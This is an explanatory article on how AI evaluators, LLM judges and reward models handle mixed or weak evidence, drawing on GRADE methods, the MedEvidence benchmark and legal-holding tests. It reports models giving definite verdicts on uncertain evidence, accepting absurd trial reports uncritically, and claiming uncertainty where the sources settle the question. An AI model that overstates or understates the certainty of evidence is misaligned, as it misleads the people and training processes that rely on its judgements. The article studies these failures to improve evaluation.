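# Teaching AI evaluators to report low-certainty evidence instead of defaulting to a verdict

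## What an evaluator must decide when the evidence is mixed

An AI evaluator is an AI system that assesses a claim or another model's answer. Developers rely on evaluators because people cannot read everything that language models write. Some of the claims evaluators assess are empirical, such as whether a drug prevents strokes or whether smaller classes raise test scores. On many such questions, the studies are few, weak or contradictory. The evaluator should then describe the evidence, and a plain yes or no is a mistake even if it later turns out to be correct. Evaluators often give a yes or no anyway, or report "we cannot tell" as "there is no effect". Anyone who wants to train or prompt evaluators to avoid these mistakes first needs to know what the correct output would have been.

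### Judges, reward models and where their scores go

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to return a verdict or a score. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual formats, in which the judge either rates a single answer, often with a whole number from 1 to 5, or compares two answers and picks the better one.

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. The training data usually consist of pairs of answers in which a person or another LLM has marked the better one, and the model learns to score that one higher. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that developers use the scores to select training examples and to rank candidate answers before a user sees one. Developers also use the scores in reinforcement learning, where a second model, the policy model, writes answers, the reward model scores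 them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. LLM judges can do this job too, so they differ from reward models more in how they are built than in what they are used for.

Many of these outputs end up in benchmarks, which developers use to compare models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call LLM judging the dominant way of evaluating language models and point to hundreds of documented commercial deployments. Other outputs go to the public as fact-checks. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million posts in English, from February to September 2025, that asked Grok or Perplexity to check a claim. LLMs also write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under posts on X. In the field study *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters across the political spectrum rated those notes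 more favourably than notes by humans.

Errors in training are the most worrying, because the policy model can learn them. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical questions under five different judges, keeping the scoring criteria fixed. Its scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, then ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on the judge, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The difference between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training under the worst one. The experiment did not single out questions with uncertain evidence, but a judge that marks down "the trials do not settle this" would presumably teach the policy model to stop writing it.

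### Questions without an answer key

Grading is easiest when the correct answer is already known. In the training set-up of *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge receives a factual question, the reference answer and the model's answer. The reward is 1 if the judge labels the model's answer correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics and programming, a simple checker or a set of tests can often replace the judge. But *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this approach works only where verifiable ground truth exists. For everything else, developers increasingly use rubrics, or explicit lists of criteria, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A rubric splits a hard judgement into smaller ones, but someone must still decide what it should require of an answer about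 a treatment whose trials disagree.

When studies of a treatment are mixed, the treatment either helps or does not, but nobody knows which. An evaluator can only check whether a conclusion fits the existing studies, so the correct report may change when a new trial comes out, even if the treatment stays the same. "Uncertain" can therefore be the complete and correct answer, whereas on a trivia question it would mean the evaluator had failed to find the answer.

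*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes fact-checking claims that lack evidence from those with conflicting evidence. A further search may help when evidence is absent, but it cannot fix a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, because the evaluator already had both sides and reported only one.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

The examples below come from medicine, which has the most developed vocabulary for this. A randomised trial assigns people to a treatment or a comparison by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. In a systematic review, researchers look for all the studies on a question by a stated method, appraise them, and often pool their results into one estimate. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data; if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated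 would contain the true effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant when a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the treatment did nothing. In most analyses, this means the 95% interval excludes zero.

A trial without a significant result has usually only failed to find a difference, perhaps because it was too small, as Altman and Bland (1995) explain in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Researchers often call such a trial "negative", which readers wrongly take to mean that the treatment does not work. In one of the paper's examples, investigators compared two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. They had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result if a worthwhile difference existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their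 confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

The mistake can lead to avoidable deaths. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had statistically significant results on their own, but the pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant trials for the long delay before doctors recognized the treatment's value. The habit persists in medical journals, and in 2026 *Negative and neutral results matter in abdominal wall surgery* was still asking authors to report the range of effects compatible with their data instead of writing "no difference". Language models have presumably been trained on many papers that make this error.

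### Four invented cases

Suppose a treatment is meant to prevent hospital admissions. Without it, 100 of every 1,000 people are admitted. The minimal important difference (MID), the smallest effect that would matter to the people affected, is 20 per 1,000, so any change smaller than 20 fewer or 20 more admissions is too small to matter. Four bodies of evidence on such a treatment might look like this, with only case C's trials open to bias:

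| Case | Estimated effect per 1,000 | 95% interval | Significant? | Report that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 fewer | 8 fewer to 6 more | No | Little or no effect |
| B | 1 fewer | 60 fewer to 58 more | No | Uncertain effect |
| C | 30 fewer, from trials open to bias | 55 fewer to 5 fewer | Yes | Possible benefit, weak evidence |
| D | Two trials: 40 fewer; 35 more | 60 to 20 fewer; 15 to 55 more | Yes, in opposite directions | Conflicting evidence |

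Cases A and B have the same estimate, and neither is significant, so an evaluator that looks only at those two facts must treat them alike. But everything in A's interval is too small to matter, so the studies support a positive finding: the treatment makes little or no difference. B's interval runs from a large benefit, 60 of the 100 expected admissions prevented, to a harm of nearly the same size, so its studies rule out very little. If each case rested on one trial with two equal groups, producing these intervals would take about 14,000 people per group in A and only about 200 in B. The p-values, which measure how unsurprising the data would be if the treatment did nothing, don't help either. They are roughly 0.78 for A and 0.97 for B, so a reader who takes a high p-value as proof of no effect would be more confident of it in B, even though A has much stronger evidence that the treatment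 makes little or no difference.

The underlying rule is old and not specific to any one school of statistics. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* states that a researcher may accept "no effect" only when the whole interval lies inside a range of effects too small to be interesting. Oxman, Lavis and colleagues (2009), in *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, make the same point for policymakers by contrasting two non-significant studies, one conclusive and one not.

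The verdict on case A therefore depends on the MID, which is a judgement about what people value. With an MID of 5 per 1,000, A's interval would extend beyond the MID in both directions, and "little or no effect" would no longer be a safe conclusion. *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, by Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues, discusses two real reviews that illustrate this. Trials of corticosteroids in sepsis, with 4,243 participants, found 3 more gastrointestinal bleeds per 1,000 (5 fewer to 13 more). If even 13 more bleeds per 1,000 is unimportant, the drugs have little or no effect on bleeding. Trials of a lower blood pressure target, with 9,595 patients, found no difference in deaths per 1,000 (10 fewer to 10 more). That interval is about as wide, but an MID near 5 per 1,000 is reasonable for deaths, so the result is compatible with an important benefit or an important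 harm.

In case C, significance can mislead an evaluator in the other direction, toward reporting that the treatment works. The interval excludes zero, but the end nearest zero, 5 fewer, is well below the MID. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the staff who decided on admissions knew which patients had received the treatment, the whole interval may be shifted by bias, and even a narrow interval would not reveal this. A report should say little more than that the studies make a benefit more plausible than it was without them.

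Case D is the one that averaging misrepresents. The two intervals are equally wide, so a simple pooled estimate gives the trials equal weight. The result is 2.5 fewer admissions, with an interval of about 17 fewer to 12 more. That interval lies wholly inside the MID, which makes D look like case A. A common alternative calculation, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, gives an interval of about 76 fewer to 71 more, which makes D look like case B. Neither result shows that one trial found a benefit and the other a harm. Readers need to know that the trials conflict, because the treatment may help one group of patients and hurt another, or one of the trials may have gone wrong.

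Giving a definite verdict on B, C or D, including "no effect", is overcommitment. Calling A uncertain is the opposite fault, false uncertainty. An evaluator that hedged on everything would get B right and A wrong. None of the four cases fits the label "insufficient data", which is for questions that no usable study addresses.

### Certainty about the evidence and confidence in the report

Certainty of evidence is how far a body of studies justifies a stated conclusion. Evaluator confidence is how probable the evaluator thinks it is that its own report is correct. Either can be high when the other is low. Case B's studies justify no firm conclusion about benefit or harm, but an evaluator that has the interval and the MID can be 99% confident that "uncertain effect" is the right report, since it only has to compare a few numbers. Conversely, if the trials are large and sound, as in case A,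 but the evaluator has received a garbled copy of the results table, the evidence is strong but the evaluator has good reason to doubt its own reading of it.

An average score can hide how confident the evaluator is. Suppose a judge rates how well the evidence supports a claim, from 1 (refuted) to 5 (supported). If it puts all its probability on 3, it is confident that the evidence is balanced. If it puts half on 1 and half on 5, it is split between two definite verdicts. The average is 3 in both cases. Liu and colleagues weight each judge by 1/(1 + variance), so the first judge gets a weight of 1 and the second, with a variance of 4, gets 0.2. This is a reasonable measure of evaluator confidence, but using it to measure certainty of evidence would get case B backwards, because a judge that is confident the effect is unclear receives the full weight.

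A judge can also be consistent and still be wrong. Two of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested gave almost the same verdicts on every repetition (a reliability above 0.95) but clearly favoured answers because of their position in the prompt. A judge that returned "no effect" on case B a thousand times in a row would look just as reliable.

Confidence in a decision is separate from certainty about the evidence. The evidence that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and deadly condition, in children with influenza or chickenpox is very weak. Oxman and colleagues note that health authorities have still advised firmly against giving it to these children, because paracetamol works as well and costs little. An evaluator would be wrong to infer strong evidence from the firm advice, or to mark the advice down because the evidence is weak.

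Abstention, finally, means declining to report at all. Low evaluator confidence can be a good reason to abstain, as with the garbled table. Low certainty of evidence is not, because the evaluator can still truthfully report that the effect is uncertain. That report is a claim about the studies that anyone can check against the interval, and it would be false in case A. An abstention makes no claim about the studies and would read the same in all four cases. The next step also differs. After an abstention, it makes sense to try another evaluator or ask an expert, whereas after a correct report of an uncertain effect, a larger trial would help much more than a second opinion. Developers who record both as "don't know" also miss faults in their own system, because they can't tell whether the evaluator  correctly read limited evidence or misread ample evidence.

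### Why GRADE is a useful model

Clinical researchers have worked on this reporting problem for decades, and their main tool is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group began developing it in 2000. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use it. Raters first choose a conclusion to rate, such as that the true effect is larger than the MID, and then rate the certainty of the evidence for it as high, moderate, low or very low. They do this separately for each important outcome and must give reasons from a fixed list, which includes imprecision (the problem in case B), risk of bias (case C) and inconsistency between studies (case D).

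GRADE is attractive for building an AI evaluator because each step leaves something to check. If the evaluator rates certainty as "low" and gives two reasons, a reader can check whether those reasons hold, which isn't possible with a bare score of 3. GRADE also has standard sentences for reporting each level of certainty, including when the evidence is very uncertain, so it can guide the evaluator's wording as well as its reasoning.

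GRADE was developed in health care, and critics in nutrition research complain that it undervalues long-running observational studies, which follow people without assigning treatments. It also leaves hard judgements to its users, such as where to set the minimal important difference (MID). *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says this threshold should reflect the values of patients or the public, but evidence on those values is usually scarce, and raters may have to rely on estimates from the literature or their own clinical experience.

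## Testing whether a model defaults to a verdict

A test for overcommitment needs questions for which someone has already worked out what the evidence supports. Systematic reviews of medical treatments are a good source of these. Cochrane has published thousands of them in a standard format, and many include a GRADE certainty rating for each finding. A tester can give a model the studies the reviewers used, ask for a conclusion and compare it with the reviewers' conclusion.

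### MedEvidence

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, built a benchmark called MedEvidence for this purpose. Its 284 questions come from 100 Cochrane reviews, and each asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model receives the studies behind the reviewers' finding, as full text where openly available and otherwise as abstracts. It writes a rationale and then picks one of five labels: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers analysed the studies but could not reach a conclusion, while "insufficient data" means that they had too little to analyse. Annotators kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis reported usable numbers, so models should rarely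 fail because the numbers are missing.

Polzak and colleagues tested 25 models from 2024 and 2025. The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions (95% interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 scored only 32.4% when it had to answer without the studies, so it was mostly not repeating reviews from its training data. Some of the weaker models did badly because they did not answer in the required format, but even correctly formatted answers were right only 58.1% of the time on average.

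Recall for each label shows whether a model defaults to a verdict, which overall accuracy doesn't. Recall is the share of questions with a given correct label for which the model chose that label. It was highest for "higher" and "lower" and lowest for "uncertain effect", on which every model did poorly. Models with at least 40% accuracy rarely answered "uncertain effect" and regularly confused it with "no difference", the same mistake an evaluator would make by reading case B as case A.

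One question was about a school trial comparing daily testing of Covid contacts with ten days of isolation. The rate of symptomatic infection under daily testing was 0.96 times the rate under isolation, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22, so it could have been anywhere from a quarter lower to about a fifth higher. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing the lack of statistical significance, and none of the other models got the question right either. Another question gave GPT-4.1 trials in which the rates of major complications in the two groups were 5% and 15%, or 2% and 8%. It also answered "no difference" because none of the differences was significant, but the reviewers had found the evidence too poor to tell.

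In both answers the model only checked whether each result was significant. This approach can also lead a model to report uncertainty wrongly. Two trials of a drug for memory and thinking problems in multiple sclerosis gave p-values of 0.036 and 0.097 for improvement as judged by clinicians. DeepSeek R1 called the results conflicting because only one was significant, and answered "uncertain effect". Both results favoured the drug, and the improvement was significant when the reviewers pooled them.

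Models were also more accurate when reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. That may be right, but a model that never chose "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data" would show the same trend however well it read the studies, because the questions with those correct answers mostly involve low-certainty evidence.

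Agreement among the studies seemed to matter even more. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.45% of questions where every study agreed with the reviewers' answer and on 41.21% where none did. This comparison is partly circular because Polzak and colleagues counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 gave the reviewers' answer when shown that study alone. For a question with only one study, this nearly repeats the original test. Two clinicians who repeated the exercise on a sample agreed with the model's classification 74% of the time. The gap is probably real, since accuracy also rose with agreement for other models, but its exact size for DeepSeek V3 isn't reliable.

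### Better instructions and a human comparison

Polzak and colleagues tried a longer prompt, which might help if the models hadn't known what was expected of them. It told the model to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each article, including the study's design and population, and grade it with a table that ranked evidence from systematic reviews of trials down to expert opinion. The model then answered from its summaries. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence.

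The experiment doesn't show why the prompt failed. The table mostly ranks types of study, but the reviewers' doubts were often about few events, missing data or unblinded assessors in randomised trials. The summaries may have left out numbers needed for the final step. Neither prompt defined the five labels, so a model had to guess where "no difference" ended and "uncertain effect" began. Three worked examples, which show the labels in use, raised Llama 4 Maverick from 44.8% to 63.2% but lowered DeepSeek V3 from 62.4% to 57.5%.

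The paper's appendix also compares the models with three clinicians from outside the project, who each answered 20 questions using the same material as the models, with about ten minutes per question. The clinicians averaged 71.7%, nine points above DeepSeek V3, and the best scored 75%, but 60 answers are too few to establish that lead. They agreed only moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For every question, at least one clinician gave the reviewers' answer, which suggests that the questions were answerable from what the models received, but 100% is not a realistic target for anyone working at that speed.

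### How the answer key affects the results

MedEvidence takes its correct answers from the reviewers' wording. If they wrote "no difference" or "no significant difference", the annotators recorded "no difference". If they wrote that a treatment reduces or "may reduce" an outcome, the annotators recorded "lower". They recorded "uncertain effect" where the reviewers said the uncertainty was too great to judge. And where the reviewers reported a difference but added that they were very uncertain about it, the annotators found the answer ambiguous and dropped the question. Applied to the four invented cases, with plausible wording by the reviewers, these rules would give:

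| Case | Report that fits | Reviewers' wording | Answer in the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Little or no effect | "No difference" | No difference |
| B | Uncertain effect | "No significant difference" | No difference |
| B | Uncertain effect | "We are uncertain" | Uncertain effect |
| C | Possible benefit, weak evidence | "May reduce admissions" | Lower |
| C | Possible benefit, weak evidence | "Reduced admissions, but we are very uncertain" | Question dropped |
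| D | Conflicting evidence | "No significant difference" | No difference |

The treatment of case B is the most damaging, because the answer key can contain the error that the test is meant to detect. Where reviewers worded a null result loosely, as they often do, a model gets the mark for taking "not significant" to mean "no effect" and loses it for reading a wide interval correctly. Some of the confusion between the two labels may therefore come from the key.

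It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a model was right to call an effect uncertain. One question was about closing a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes. Three trials had compared closure with drug treatment, and their main results had p-values of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08. The third also found significantly fewer strokes with closure when its investigators grouped patients by the treatment they actually received. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", while the key and 16 of 24 models gave "no difference". Polzak and colleagues fault DeepSeek V3 for giving weight to the extra analyses, since reviewers normally compare patients by the group they were randomly assigned to. That is a fair criticism of its reasoning, but its answer could still be correct if the pooled confidence interval included a difference that would matter to patients. This can't be checked from the key, which records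 neither the interval nor a minimal important difference.

Coding "may reduce" as "lower" is easier to defend, because the evidence points that way and "uncertain effect" would discard that information. But the test then cannot detect overstatement, because a model scores a point for answering "lower" whether it treats the benefit as proven or as barely more likely than not. A tester could fix this by asking for the certainty as a separate answer, since MedEvidence stores the reviewers' certainty rating wherever they gave one.

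Dropping questions probably makes the models look better than they are. Models are most likely to claim an unsupported benefit when a set of weak studies all seem to show one, and many questions of that kind were dropped. More of the remaining "uncertain effect" questions presumably have non-significant results, which may be why models confused that label with "no difference" in particular. One question with a weak but seemingly positive result remained under another label. A trial with only 12 patients found that the drug doxepin significantly reduced fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease, but the reviewers judged the data insufficient. DeepSeek R1 answered "lower", and no model got the question right.

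MedEvidence also has no label for conflicting evidence, so case D has to go under another label. Adding a label for it would not be enough, because fact-checking systems return one-sided verdicts even when given evidence for both sides.

MedEvidence is still good evidence that these models overcommitted, but it can't show precisely how often. On the Covid question, every model missed the uncertainty that the reviewers had stated outright.

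### Newer models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts, with "yes", "no" and "no evidence" as the possible answers. The model saw only the questions, so it had to answer from memory. It scored 67.8%, while always answering "yes" would have scored about 61%. It was right on 76% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes", but on only 37% of those whose correct answer was "no evidence".

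Wang and Chen's figures suggest that GPT-5 frequently answered "no evidence", but often to the wrong questions. This complicates their conclusion that it tends to express too little uncertainty. The answer key marked 1,054 questions as "no evidence", and GPT-5 missed roughly 660 of them. Only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were correct, so it must have given that answer about 1,300 times, including roughly 900 times when the key didn't call for it. The key, written by GPT-4o, also contains errors, as a manual check found 86 of 100 sampled items fully consistent with their sources.

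An evaluator may be more likely to give a verdict when it has studies to read, as it usually does. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 203 MedEvidence questions with definite answers. They replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. Given only the altered question, the models often answered "uncertain". Given the altered trial reports as well, they mostly accepted what the reports said, even when the treatment was a bowling ball or mustard gas. Telling the models to be sceptical helped a little, but the false treatments then raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model.

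This is an imperfect test of overcommitment, because it is reasonable to accept a trial report that says an unfamiliar drug works. Mo and colleagues leave open where a model should stop trusting its sources. But the models treated the absurd reports much like the merely unfamiliar ones, so they seem to have been summarising the text without assessing its credibility. An evaluator that does this will also fail to mark down a biased trial.

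A model can also mistake weak evidence for strong evidence by counting it twice. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial of erenumab, a migraine drug. They then offered it a later analysis of the same trial and a report of a separate trial. When they asked which paper came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten runs. In five fresh runs, they asked it to weigh the evidence with the later analysis added, and it counted that analysis as independent support every time. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug. In each of two further cases, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four runs in five to none. Five cases are not many, but they show that asking a model questions about evidence can miss an error that appears when it has to use the evidence.

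The most recent results are in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). The systems tested had to find studies on the web, with the Cochrane reviews filtered out, and then write a paragraph. Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of these paragraphs contradicted the corresponding review on at least one point. Jung and colleagues examined 20 runs closely and found faulty synthesis in 18, including some that overstated the certainty of evidence that was "very uncertain". Newer models do better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a measure that combines a paragraph's correctness with its coverage of the reviewers' conclusions, compared with 0.337 for the best of the original systems. The measure also penalises omissions and unsupported details, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less overcommitment.

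### Two opposite failures in law

Testers can measure this fault more cleanly in legal research, where they can remove the right answer and be certain it is gone. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used the 5,314 test items of CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must pick that case's holding (the point of law it decided) from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

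When the correct holding was missing, the six ordinary language models still picked one in 38% to 86% of items. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. One of them, Jev, made this mistake less often than any of the six, but it also rejected the correct holding far more often when it was there. Some of the results were:

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there | Accuracy |
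|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 21.8% | 58.1% | 43.6% |

A developer who tracked only overcommitment, shown in the first column, would have chosen Qwen3-8B, a small model that Demir describes as unusable for the task. It rarely picked a wrong holding because it answered "none" to most questions of either kind. Accuracy is also inadequate on its own because it treats the two errors as equally bad, although a false citation can end up in a court filing, while a needless "none" wastes some of a lawyer's time.

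Demir calls the choice of "none" abstention, but in the terms used here it is a report about the material, closest to "insufficient data".

An evaluator can also fail in the opposite way, by reporting uncertainty about a question that its sources settle. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) gave models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled an earlier decision, and asked whether the one case had overruled the other. The correct answer was "true" for all 236 pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "true" only 100 times. It could find the answer in most of these opinions, because when the researchers asked it to name the overruled decisions from the same texts, it got 173 of 236 right.

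GPT-5 was right on 178 pairs, answered "unknown" on three, and answered "false" on 55, even though the opinion stated the overruling. Counting only the "unknown" answers would have missed nearly all of its errors. A model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%, so Zhang and colleagues also asked the question backwards, with the earlier case supposedly overruling the later one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "false" to every reversed question.

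### Building a test that measures both faults

A test for evaluators therefore needs questions on which the evidence supports a definite answer, questions on which it doesn't, and a separate error rate for each. Overcommitment is the share of uncertain, conflicting or insufficient cases that receive a definite verdict. False uncertainty is the share of settled cases that don't receive one. Definite verdicts in the wrong direction need their own count, or errors like GPT-5's 55 denials will go unnoticed.

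Matched pairs, such as cases A and B, would make the test harder to pass by habit. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, a model that always gives a verdict or always hedges scores zero. The tester should set the correct answers from the interval, the MID and the known flaws of the studies, because the reviewers' phrasing is too imprecise to use as an answer key. The test should still include findings that point in one direction but deserve little trust, with the model reporting certainty as a separate answer. Someone would need to rate the certainty of those findings beforehand.

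## Rating a body of evidence with GRADE, step by step

GRADE is a procedure for producing the certainty ratings that such a test needs. Its guidance is spread across many articles, some out of date, so a group of GRADE methodologists published a shorter version, Core GRADE, in seven BMJ articles in 2025. Core GRADE covers comparisons of one treatment with one alternative, which is enough for the four invented cases. But it isn't the GRADE Working Group's official guidance, which Cochrane says is the new GRADE Book. The book includes major changes based on decision thresholds, so anyone collecting ratings should record which version the raters followed.

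A Core GRADE rater states a question, picks the conclusion to rate and sets a starting level of certainty based on the type of study. The rater then lowers the level for any of five problems (risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias), occasionally raises it, and ends with a rating of high, moderate, low or very low.

### Choosing the conclusion to rate

In *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025), a question specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. "Among people like these, does the treatment lead to fewer hospital admissions than no treatment?" is specific enough to rate, whereas "Does the treatment work?" is too vague.

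Next, the rater needs the effect in absolute terms, because the number of events is what matters to patients. Halving a risk prevents one event per 100 people if the risk was 2%, but 20 per 100 if it was 40%. Trials usually report relative effects, which vary less between groups of patients, so the rater applies the pooled relative effect to an estimate of the risk without treatment.

The rater also chooses a threshold, either zero effect (the "null") or the MID. In Guyatt and colleagues' approach, the pooled estimate then determines the conclusion to rate, which they call the target. If the threshold is the MID, the target is "an important effect" when the estimate is beyond the MID and "little or no effect" when it is smaller. If the threshold is zero, the target is usually "some effect" in the direction of the estimate. Setting an MID requires a value judgement, which reviewers may leave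 to guideline panels by choosing zero.

### Separating "no effect" from "uncertain effect"

Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance, and raters judge it from the confidence interval. They rate down if the interval crosses the threshold, usually by two levels if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Guyatt and colleagues use the example of a lower dose of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The lower dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. With a minimal important difference (MID) of 10 deaths, the target of the rating is an important benefit. Because the interval also includes an important harm, raters lower the certainty from high to low.

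This rule goes wrong when the threshold is zero and the estimate is close to it. In case A, the estimate is 1 fewer admission, so the target would be a benefit. The interval, 8 fewer to 6 more, includes zero, so raters would go down one level. They would then have moderate certainty that the treatment reduces admissions, when the trials show that any effect is too small to matter. Larger trials would not solve this, because if the true effect is zero, about 95% of intervals will include zero however narrow they are.

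Zeng and colleagues solve the problem by changing the target of the rating. Raters first consider which MIDs are plausible. If the estimate is smaller than all of them, raters change the target from "some effect" to "little or no effect". If it is larger than all of them, they keep the original target. If it falls in between, they can choose either target as long as they explain why. Raters who have changed the target then rate down for imprecision if the interval crosses either end of the range of effects too small to matter, which runs from the MID for benefit to the MID for harm. They don't rate down if the whole interval lies inside that range.

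Trials of a lower blood pressure target, for example, found no difference in deaths per 1,000 (10 fewer to 10 more). An estimate of zero is smaller than any plausible MID, so the claim being rated is that the lower target has little or no effect on deaths. With an MID of about 5 deaths per 1,000, the interval extends beyond the MID in both directions. Zeng and colleagues would therefore rate down at least one level and perhaps two, leaving moderate or low certainty in that claim.

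Small trials can pass the same check. Three trials with a total of 122 patients compared two kinds of exercise for knee pain. On a 10-point pain scale, the difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from 0.37 lower to 0.76 higher. Published MIDs for such scales range from one to two points, so every difference in the interval is too small to matter, and Zeng and colleagues do not rate the evidence down. An evaluator that treated every small trial as inconclusive would misjudge this evidence.

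This procedure never uses "uncertain effect" as a target. When the interval is wide, the conclusion is still "little or no effect", only with less certainty, and that can describe the evidence poorly. If every size of effect was equally plausible before the trials, Case B's interval (60 fewer to 58 more) leaves about a 49% chance that the effect is too small to matter, a 26% chance of an important benefit and a 24% chance of an important harm. "Little or no effect" describes the blood pressure trials somewhat better, with about a 67% chance that the effect is too small to matter.

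A developer could deal with this by having the evaluator report an uncertain effect when the target is "little or no effect" and the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. This rule is stricter than Zeng and colleagues' approach, because it would also apply to the blood pressure trials. But it clearly separates the two labels that the models in MedEvidence confused.

Early trials often find large effects that later trials fail to repeat. Guyatt and colleagues therefore suggest checking the sample size when the relative reduction in risk is above 40%, or possibly above 30%, even if the interval does not cross the threshold. They compare it with the optimal information size, which is the number of people a single trial would need to detect a modest reduction of 20% or 25%. At the 10% risk of admission in the invented cases, that is roughly 4,000 to 6,400 people,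 and raters should consider rating down if the trials together enrolled fewer.

### Starting levels and risk of bias

Randomised trials start at high certainty. Non-randomised studies start at low certainty, as Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 4*. In these studies, people who take a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health, and statistical adjustment can't be relied on to remove all of these differences.

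Harms that only treated people can suffer are an exception to the usual starting level. One study followed more than 97,000 people after a colonoscopy and found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Hardly anyone has these problems in a given month without a colonoscopy, so the study gives high-certainty evidence even though it had no comparison group.

Risk of bias refers to flaws in a study's design or conduct that could push its result in one direction. Common flaws in trials include staff being able to foresee which group the next patient will join, patients or assessors knowing who received the treatment, and outcomes missing for many patients. A flaw can matter for one outcome but not another. Knowing the treatment may change how an assessor rates pain, but it will not change whether they record a death.

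Raters label each study as having a low or high risk of bias and check how much weight each group has in the pooled result. If the high-risk studies have more than roughly 55% to 65% of the weight, raters usually pool all the studies and rate down. Otherwise, they compare the two groups' results. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, patients left hospital 1.0 day earlier in the low-risk trials and 4.4 days earlier in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not rate down. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers could have used all the trials without rating down, because the flaws would apparently have had little effect on the results.

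The direction of the bias matters too. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, patients who took it did not report more side effects. Doctors who know that a patient is taking an extra drug tend to blame it for symptoms, so bias would have made primaquine look more harmful than it was. The lack of blinding therefore did not weaken the finding that primaquine did no important harm, and the reviewers did not rate down the evidence. An evaluator that rates down every unblinded trial would wrongly lower the certainty here.

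### Inconsistency

*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) defines inconsistency as unexplained variation in results between studies. Differences in patients or treatments do not by themselves count as inconsistency. If trials of different patients reach similar results, the conclusion applies more widely.

Raters rate down if the estimates differ substantially, the intervals barely overlap and many estimates lie on each side of the threshold. The rating can therefore change with the target. In 13 trials of an anaesthetic injection after knee replacement, pain fell by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale. All but one trial favoured the injection, so the evidence for some benefit is consistent. But five estimates were below an MID of 10 points and eight were at or above it, so raters would go down a level if the target were an important benefit.

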